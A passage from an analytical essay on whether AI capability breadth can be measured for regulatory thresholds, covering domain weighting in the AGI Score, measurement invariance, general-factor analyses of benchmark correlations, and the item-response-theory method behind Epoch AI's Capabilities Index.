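So far, though, this framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill them, Burnell and Kelly launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

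### The choice of weights

The CHC theory does not specify how much each domain should count in an AI score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory is independent of any AI developer, but that people designing an AI battery still choose the weights and decide how to adapt the tests and treat memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which the AGI Score leaves out. By that measure, a system with perfect reasoning but no sensorimotor ability scores at most 50%.

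GPT-5's score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. It would be 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted. It would be about 32% if long-term memory storage carried half the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other tests, but the same may not be true of models. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory, and recommend publishing all ten scores. A threshold could use those scores directly by setting a minimum for each domain that matters, although someone would still have to choose the minimums.

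### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

A harder problem is that a test can measure one ability in people and something else in a model. Hendrycks and colleagues' reading tests include counting the letters in a word. A person who can't do this probably reads poorly. GPT-4 earned full marks for writing but none for letters, which are hard for it to pick out because it processes text in chunks called tokens.

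Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that a test work the same way in different groups. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple model of a test item:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item and ξ is the underlying ability. The loading, λ, is how strongly the ability affects the score, α is the score when ξ is zero, and ε is random noise. Strict invariance requires that people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores:

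F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

If α or λ differs between people and models, equal scores do not imply equal ability. Sühr and colleagues compare assuming that they do to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Personality and attitude questionnaires provide the clearest evidence that tests designed for people can fail when given to models. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychometric instruments to 56 models. Questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The correlation between opposite statements ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, because the models mostly agreed or disagreed with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals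 a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier test of three models, whose answers also lacked the five-factor structure that psychologists find in people.

These results do not carry over directly to ability tests such as Raven's matrices, which a model cannot solve simply by agreeing. But Haznitrama and colleagues found signs of a similar problem. People scored 0.900 on the box test from memory and 0.981 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even though the models always had a record of earlier moves, so their main difficulty was using the information.

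Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were difficult for both models and people. The typical correlation between two people was 0.787. GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) came close to this, but the other eight models had correlations that were near zero or negative. This suggests the problem may shrink as models improve, though the evidence comes from only two models.

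One reply is that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that even an established index of human values fails the requirement across countries, and that the index's creator rejects it. A better reply for a breadth threshold follows from Dhar and colleagues' argument for counting tasks. A regulator can check whether a system can plan a trip or recall a story without claiming that it has the same mental ability as a person.

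This reply works, but it makes the battery less informative. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because they know how human abilities correlate. Without similar knowledge about AI models, testers can apply a result only to tasks much like those in the test, and they need many more tasks to measure breadth.

Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. A developer that trains its model heavily on law can raise the model's average score a lot without making it more capable in general.

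### Leaked questions and missing abilities

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorized answers. The AGI Score is vulnerable because many of its pass marks use public datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues keep their two sets of Raven's matrices private and recommend rewording questions to see whether performance drops. Haznitrama and colleagues generate their text matrices with a program, which can produce new ones for each test. Burnell and colleagues call for private tasks and an independent auditor. Leaked questions usually make a safety threshold more cautious, because inflated scores trigger precautions too early.

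A battery that misses an important ability is more dangerous, because a system could become able to improve itself while its score stays low. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack. A battery can also miss improvements in familiar abilities beyond the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems would get the same 10% for mathematics.

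### The domains that AI research uses

AI research draws on most of the ten domains, but not equally. Researchers need reading and writing to follow the literature, mathematics to analyse methods and results, and reasoning to work out why an experiment failed. Long-term memory matters in projects that last for weeks. The retrieval tests include listing several solutions to a practical problem, which is a small part of coming up with research ideas. Visual processing matters mainly for reading charts, and auditory processing hardly matters.

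Leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 63%, so these less relevant domains aren't the main reason its score is low. A bigger problem is that the AGI Score doesn't test programming, which makes up much of the work in AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure basic cognitive abilities instead of specialised professional skills. The battery also doesn't test the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing.

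In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which they define as AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development and create much more advanced systems without human input. They note that such systems can arrive before or after AGI.

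## Whether AI models have a single general ability

If AI models had one general ability that determined how well they did at everything, a few tests would be enough to measure breadth. Testers could use those tests to estimate a model's general ability and infer how well it would do in untested domains, such as the programming and research judgment that the AGI Score doesn't test. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have such an ability, and researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to AI models.

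The debate began in 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. A set of tests has a positive manifold if every pair of tests correlates positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that sets of tests given to people almost always have one. A single factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

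### From correlations to a factor

Suppose a tester gives three tests to a large group of models and finds these correlations:

| | Programming | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Law** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so there is a positive manifold. The tester can summarise it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. The tester first rescales each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Repeated multiplication then gives the weights:

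1. Give each test a weight of 1.
2. In each row of the table, multiply every correlation by the weight of its column, and add up the results. The new weights are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.3.
3. Do the same with the new weights, which gives 5.78, 6.03 and 5.49.
4. Continue until all three weights grow by the same factor in every round. Here that factor is 2.40.

This growth factor is the first eigenvalue. It equals the variance of the weighted sum, called the first component, when the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The first component accounts for 80% of the total variance (2.40 divided by 3). Its final weights are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.55, so it is close to a plain average of the three tests.

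If the tests were unrelated, each of the three components would account for a third of the variance. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

[1 + (K − 1) r] / K

A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the average correlation is high.

A principal component mixes what the tests have in common with whatever is peculiar to each one, such as confusing wording or errors in the answer key. Factor analysis separates the two. It treats each score as a shared factor multiplied by that test's loading, plus a part specific to the test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so the tester can solve for them:

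λ²(programming) = 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.69

The squared loadings for mathematics and law are 0.93 and 0.53. The three squared loadings add up to 2.14, which is 71% of the total variance, but this one factor accounts for 100% of the variance that the tests share. The same table can therefore yield 80%, 71% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of the total variance or the shared variance. Published figures vary for the same reasons.

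The tester also has to decide how many factors to keep. The usual method is parallel analysis, in which the tester generates random data for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data.

### One large factor in most studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews the early work on general ability in AI models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had tried to group the tests by separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll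 theory, but that grouping did not fit the data. They argued that the general factor reflected achievement (what a model has learned) rather than intelligence.

Four later analyses use larger or newer samples. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Haznitrama and colleagues used standard benchmarks for their 156-model analysis instead of their own clinical tests. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and 19 of them had scores on all five main benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 results published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu's sample had 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

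| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Size of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 (over eight benchmarks) | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79.4% of total variance |

Parallel analysis supported a single factor in every study except Kearns's, where it supported five. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would produce, and the second was 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57. However, the studies are not fully independent. Zhu took scores from the same company that Haznitrama and colleagues used, and Kearns used a later version of the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used.

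After removing the first component (the general factor), Krakauer found that competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school word problems with writing short programs (0.53). Correlations between these two pairs were negative, as low as −0.80 for school word problems and graduate-level science. Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade off one kind of ability against another.

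The negative correlations are weak evidence that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate, because the method almost guarantees them. The first component is close to a plain average, so after it is removed, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test has to be offset on other tests. If the five remainders vary equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The positive correlations within each group are better evidence, although parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor.

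Zhu also extracted three factors as an experiment, although parallel analysis supported only one. The three factors corresponded roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics problems, and two of the three pairs had correlations of about 0.7. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds one dominant dimension and calls what is left "Claudiness". Separate abilities may exist, but they account for much less of the variation among models than the general factor does.

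### Release date and model size

Newer and larger models do better at almost everything, and this alone makes their scores on different tasks correlate. Vocabulary and shoe size similarly rise together among children of different ages, although neither affects the other. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the data are sparse and cover a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

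In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five main benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% on each of two benchmarks, their scores would have a correlation of 0.6 even if they had nothing in common except improvement over time.

Krakauer tested this explanation by detrending the scores, which means fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and measuring how far each model is above or below it. All ten correlations between these differences were positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models above the line on one benchmark tended to be above it on the others, which a shared trend cannot explain.

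Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change ranges from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33.

Even after adjusting for date, models differ in size, since companies release small models in the same month as their largest ones. Kearns found that scores on the main factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and that size accounted for 47% of the variance in those scores. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

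Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size. The thesis supports this with a more complex statistical model that includes size, in which two factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance replace the dominant one. But a version without size produces nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. Both versions rescale the scores to allow for guessing and for performance levelling off near the top, so the split probably comes from the rescaling. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is more convincing. It suggests that size explains some of the correlation between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

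Zhu adjusted for both date and training compute in the 58 models whose compute was known. The first factor's share fell by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when Zhu adjusted for date alone on the same models. The general factor therefore remains after adjustment for date, for size, and for date and compute together, although the last check used a small sample.

These adjustments may also remove too much. Newer and larger models are more capable, so if more computing power raises a general ability, and that ability raises every score, then adjusting for size removes part of what the tester wanted to measure. But the same data could also arise if computing power raised a dozen separate abilities at once, with no general ability involved. Zhu accepts that a strong positive manifold is equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

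### Copies, shared training and overlapping tests

Statistical methods for human tests assume that the people in a sample are separate individuals from a larger population. But AI models share training data and methods, and many are modified copies of other models. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591, mainly to remove redundant ones. Kearns doubts that there is a stable population of models, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

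Near-copies make a sample look larger than it is, so researchers will be too confident about the exact size of the factor. But near-copies do not necessarily make the factor look larger. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Overlap between tests is harder to deal with, since most benchmarks reward following written instructions and answering in a set format, whatever their subject. Krakauer adds that developers work to raise scores on the benchmarks they know about. If every company trains for the same popular tests, and richer companies do more of it, this spending will make scores rise together. Adjusting for date and size would not fully remove this effect.

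### From a factor to an ability

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is a pattern in test scores, from psychological g, which would be a real capacity that causes the pattern. Studies of AI models provide strong evidence for psychometric g. This does not imply psychological g, because a general factor can appear without any general ability.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. If each test draws equally on 60 of 100 small, unrelated skills, chosen at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With five such tests, the first component accounts for 68% of the variance, which is more than g typically does in people, even though none of the skills is general.

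Later theories lead to a similar result in other ways. According to mutualism, separate abilities help each other develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn mathematics. According to process overlap theory, different tests draw on some of the same mental processes.

AI models may have a more unified ability. Most large language models have a similar architecture and learn by predicting text, so a single improvement in how a model learns could raise its performance in many subjects. The makeup of the factor is also fairly stable. When Krakauer added models in order of release and recalculated the first component on four benchmarks, its direction never changed by more than 0.57 degrees in one step, although on the five-benchmark battery, which adds graduate science, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. But a stable factor does not require a single mechanism either, because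 Thomson's 100 skills would produce the same factor every time as long as the tests kept drawing on the same ones.

Factor analysis is also limited because it describes differences among models, not how any one model works. Suppose every AI company sells a system made of a coordinator and five specialist models, one for each domain, and richer companies build better specialists. Richer companies' systems will then score higher in all five domains, and the analysis will find a strong general factor. But each system still consists of separate specialists, and removing its programming model would not affect its legal ability.

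To learn more, researchers would need experiments, such as training a model in one domain to see whether it improves in others, or disabling part of a model to see which abilities it loses. Kearns suggests that future work could intervene on the internal circuits linked to capabilities, since correlations alone cannot establish what causes a score.

### Why a strong factor is not breadth

Even a real general ability would not guarantee breadth. Here are the scores of four hypothetical models, with a pass mark of 60:

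| | Programming | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| **Model B** | 70 | 60 | 12 |
| **Model C** | 80 | 70 | 14 |
| **Model D** | 90 | 80 | 16 |

Every correlation is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for 100% of the variance, but all four models negotiate very poorly. If the pattern continued, a model would need a programming score of 310 to pass negotiation. Factor analysis does not reveal this because it rescales each test around its own average, so the rescaled scores show which models negotiate better than others but not whether any negotiates well.

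Models can also be broad without their scores showing a general factor. This would happen if ten models all scored between 85 and 95 in every domain, with only random differences between them.

In Krakauer's data, breadth may have increased while the general factor weakened. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average score was 59%, and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among seven released over the next six months, the average score was 80%, but the first component's share was 77%. Krakauer attributes the change to companies specialising in different ways. Seven models per period is too few to establish a trend.

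A narrow set of tests can also produce a very strong factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and finds that the first component accounts for 95.25% of the variance, a larger share than in any of the four studies that covered several subjects. A regulator who used the factor's size to measure breadth would conclude that these ten models were exceptionally broad, even though they were tested in only one field.

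Factor analysis is least able to find the most serious weaknesses that models share, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variance for a factor to explain. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "dimension gap" for capabilities that a set of benchmarks cannot detect, either because no benchmark tests them or because the models in the sample hardly differ in them. Long-term memory storage is a likely example, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it in the AGI Score.

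Factor analysis can also miss weak differences between abilities. In Zhu's data, a second factor would have needed to explain more than 13% of the total variance (an eigenvalue above 1.57) to stand out from chance, so a real but smaller difference between, say, programming and scientific judgment could go unnoticed.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that standard benchmarks may miss the ability to solve picture puzzles. Models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would have been little help in predicting which of these models could solve the puzzles. The comparison involved very few models, however, and the true correlation could be considerably higher.

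### The effect on the first premise

The case for a breadth threshold requires a valid measure of breadth. The studies support the more limited claim that a single score can place most models in roughly the right order on tasks like the ones tested. This ranking is useful for tracking progress, but it does not show how many kinds of task a model does competently.

A general score can also mispredict performance in a particular domain. Suppose that scores on a law test have a standard deviation of 15 points and that the general factor accounts for 80% of their variance. Predictions based on the factor will typically be off by about 7 points, and roughly one model in twenty will score more than 13 points above or below its prediction. An error that large could easily put the prediction on the wrong side of a pass mark. If nobody has tested a domain, nobody can know how large the errors are.

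Construct validity also requires evidence that the tests measure different things. Kearns explains two standard conditions. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to say that it measures mathematics in particular.

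Existing benchmarks satisfy the first condition much better than the second. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a small gap in the right direction. By a standard measure of how evenly variance is spread, Krakauer's five benchmarks distinguish among models about as well as 1.2 unrelated ones would. A developer that adds a sixth benchmark of the same kind will learn very little more about its models, even though its battery will look broader.

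A tester can still measure breadth by counting the domains a model passes when benchmark scores are highly correlated, but needs separate evidence that each test represents work in its domain and that its pass mark corresponds to competence. Correlations with other benchmarks cannot provide this evidence. For a law test, the tester could instead give the model real legal tasks in several formats and have lawyers judge the results.

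The first premise can therefore still hold if breadth is measured by a set of domain scores with justified pass marks, including domains in which current models do badly. For a breadth threshold, the most useful new tests are those that the general score predicts poorly, because they can reveal a gap that a high overall score would hide.

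## Turning many benchmarks into one capability score

Averaging benchmark scores works only if every model is tested on the same benchmarks, which rarely happens. Developers stop running a benchmark once their models saturate it, and older models score close to zero on its replacement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

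### Models and benchmarks on one scale

The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In the ECI, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

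The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark therefore separates models close to its own difficulty well, but gives little information about models far above or below it.

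Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions. Developers often publish only a benchmark's total score, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one question with partial credit.

### Filling a table with gaps

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of their table was empty. Their program skips the empty cells. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

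A small example shows how two models can end up on the same scale even though they share only one test:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 88% | 50% | – |
| **Model B** | – | 73% | 27% |

Suppose that all three tests have a slope of 0.1 and that the easy test has a difficulty of 120. Turning the formula around gives a model's capability from its score s:

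C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

1. Model A scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, at 140.
2. Model A scored 50% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is also 140.
3. Model B scored 73% on the middle test, which puts it 10 points higher, at 150.
4. Model B scored 27% on the hard test, so that test is 10 points above Model B, at 160.

The formula can now predict the missing scores. Model A should get about 12% on the hard test, and Model B should get about 95% on the easy one.

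Every value on Model B's side of the table depends on the one shared test. If Model B had scored 80% on it, it would be at 154 and the hard test at 164. If the middle test had a slope of 0.05, Model B would be at 160. In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and four scores are too few to estimate them, so the index needs many models with several tests in common. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

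### Anchors and error bars

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two fixed points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

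Ho and colleagues calculated their error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the total error rose by 5%. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It reports each model's mean capability, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval, because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

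The calculation assumes that each score contains some random noise. If μ is the expected score and s_b is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, the standard deviation is

2 s_b √(μ(1 − μ))

The noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, but so does the effect of capability on the score. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the approximate uncertainty in a model's capability from a single score:

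2 s_b / (α √(μ(1 − μ)))

With a slope of 0.1 and noise of 10 percentage points, a score of 50% gives a model's capability to within about 4 points, while a score of 97% gives it only to within about 12.

### Where the leading models stand

Epoch AI gave these scores for selected models, using data from September 1, 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
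| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is close to the 165.5 that the trend predicted for early September. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

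### The choice of benchmarks

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but many selections would meet those criteria. Ho and colleagues tested how much the selection matters by recalculating the index 100 times, each time dropping some of their benchmarks at random. The leading models' rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the apparent pace by about a fifth in either direction.

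This test probably understates the problem, because every random selection came from the same pool. Ho and colleagues think their pool leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and dropping benchmarks at random does not correct a lean that most of them share. The weighting also depends partly on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. If one benchmark were published as two halves, the same questions would count about twice as much.

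The Artificial Analysis (2026) index gives GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, while the ECI puts Astra two points ahead. The choice of benchmarks may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two indices also use different methods.

There is less evidence that training for popular benchmarks inflates the index. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they do not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

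A model's score can also shift slightly even if the model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and new results for other models can affect the fit. If a law set a threshold at 162, a model scoring close to that could be below the threshold in the spring and above it in the autumn.

### Too few hard tests

Saturation makes the newest models hard to place on the capability scale. By the formula, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 170 should score about 99%. That small difference in score represents more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. If 5% of the answers were wrong and nobody corrected for it, a perfect model would score 95% and appear to have an ECI of about 159.

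New, harder benchmarks help only once some models do reasonably well on them. When nearly every score is close to zero, the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and many combinations of difficulty and slope fit them equally well. Ho and colleagues believe that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An overestimate would inflate the capability scores of the first models to do well on such a benchmark, because the index gives more credit for harder benchmarks.

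The intervals in the table reflect this. Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide, while GPT-5.1's is 2.3. Some of the difference comes from Fable's distance from the anchors, and GPT-4's interval is wider still. But Fable's is the one that matters for a threshold, since new models are the ones that might cross it. At 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. A cautious regulator could act when the top of a model's interval reaches the threshold, which would typically give about three months' more warning than waiting for the central estimate to do so.

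### One number for an uneven profile

Like any general score, the ECI can hide an uneven profile. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the overall index. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, while Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a software engineering score of 167. Astra leads overall, but a laboratory that mainly wanted help with coding might do better with Fable.

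The index is especially unhelpful for specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, has an ECI of 95.6 in Epoch AI's data. LLaMA-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size and eight months older, has 96.0. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A threshold based on the ECI could therefore miss a model that specialises in AI research.

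Even the highest scores do not guarantee competence at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Equal steps and equal gains

Even if Epoch AI solved all these problems and ranked every model correctly, the distances between the scores might mean very little.

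An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. It says a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that changes in the slope of the trend show faster or slower progress.

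The objection is that these equal steps come from the formula, not the data. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, gains from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each count as ten points of capability, but only because the method assumes an S-curve of one particular shape. If we replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any function that preserves order, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores stay exactly the same but the distances between models change.

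There is no strong reason to expect a programming test and a test of identifying countries from photographs to follow the same curve, though a defender of the index could still reject the redrawn curves because they would no longer share the original shape. The data do not settle which shape is right either. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%.

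The same gain in benchmark performance may also matter much more for some uses than for others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has almost no chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake, while at 99% its chance is 37%. That improvement matters less to someone who checks every step, because it only leaves them fewer mistakes to correct.

Many people were less impressed by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the later jump was larger on the index, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models make the estimate unreliable. A unit may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

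### How a change of scale creates an acceleration

Here are four hypothetical models, released a year apart, on three scales:

| | Capability index | Time horizon | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 130 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| **Year 2** | 140 | 1 hour | 75% |
| **Year 3** | 150 | 4 hours | 87.5% |
| **Year 4** | 160 | 16 hours | 93.75% |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The table assumes that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, which Epoch AI says was roughly true when the index launched. The last column assumes that the failure rate on some set of tasks halves with every ten points.

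All three scales put the models in the same order, but progress looks different on each. The index rises steadily, by 10 points every year. The time horizon accelerates, growing by 45 minutes in the first interval and by 12 hours in the last, which is 16 times as much. The share of tasks completed rises by 25 percentage points in the first interval and by only 6.25 in the last, so progress seems to slow to a quarter of its original pace. Taking the logarithm of the time horizons would remove their acceleration.

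Changes in the tests can have a similar effect. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list date from 2024 or later, and many of these involve mathematics, programming or long tasks, which reasoning models are particularly good at. If the upper part of the index relies more on reasoning than the lower part, some of the acceleration in 2024 may have come from testing new models on what they do best.

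Ho and colleagues note that growth in time horizons sped up at about the same time, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. This would be stronger support if the two measures were independent, but they could share the same distortion, because the time-horizon tasks are mostly software work and the longer ones also reward multi-step reasoning.

### Thresholds on level and thresholds on rate

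None of this matters much for a threshold on level. A line between the third and fourth models in the table separates the same models on all three scales, because any rescaling that preserves order moves the line along with the scores. Such a threshold only requires that models near the line be ranked reliably. Since scores shift when Epoch AI updates the index, a regulator would do better to set the threshold by a reference model, such as "at least as capable as Claude Fable 5", than by a number.

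Predicting when a model will cross the threshold is harder. Suppose the threshold is 170 on the index, which corresponds to a time horizon of 64 hours. If the index keeps rising by 10 points a year, a model will reach the threshold in one year. If the time horizon keeps rising by 12 hours a year, as it did in the last interval, that will take four years. The third premise is about having enough time to act, so it depends on the choice of scale even when the threshold does not. The scale on which progress has been most regular gives the better forecast. The ECI does fairly well by that standard, because the scores of leading models have followed roughly straight lines over time, even though the calculation uses no release dates.

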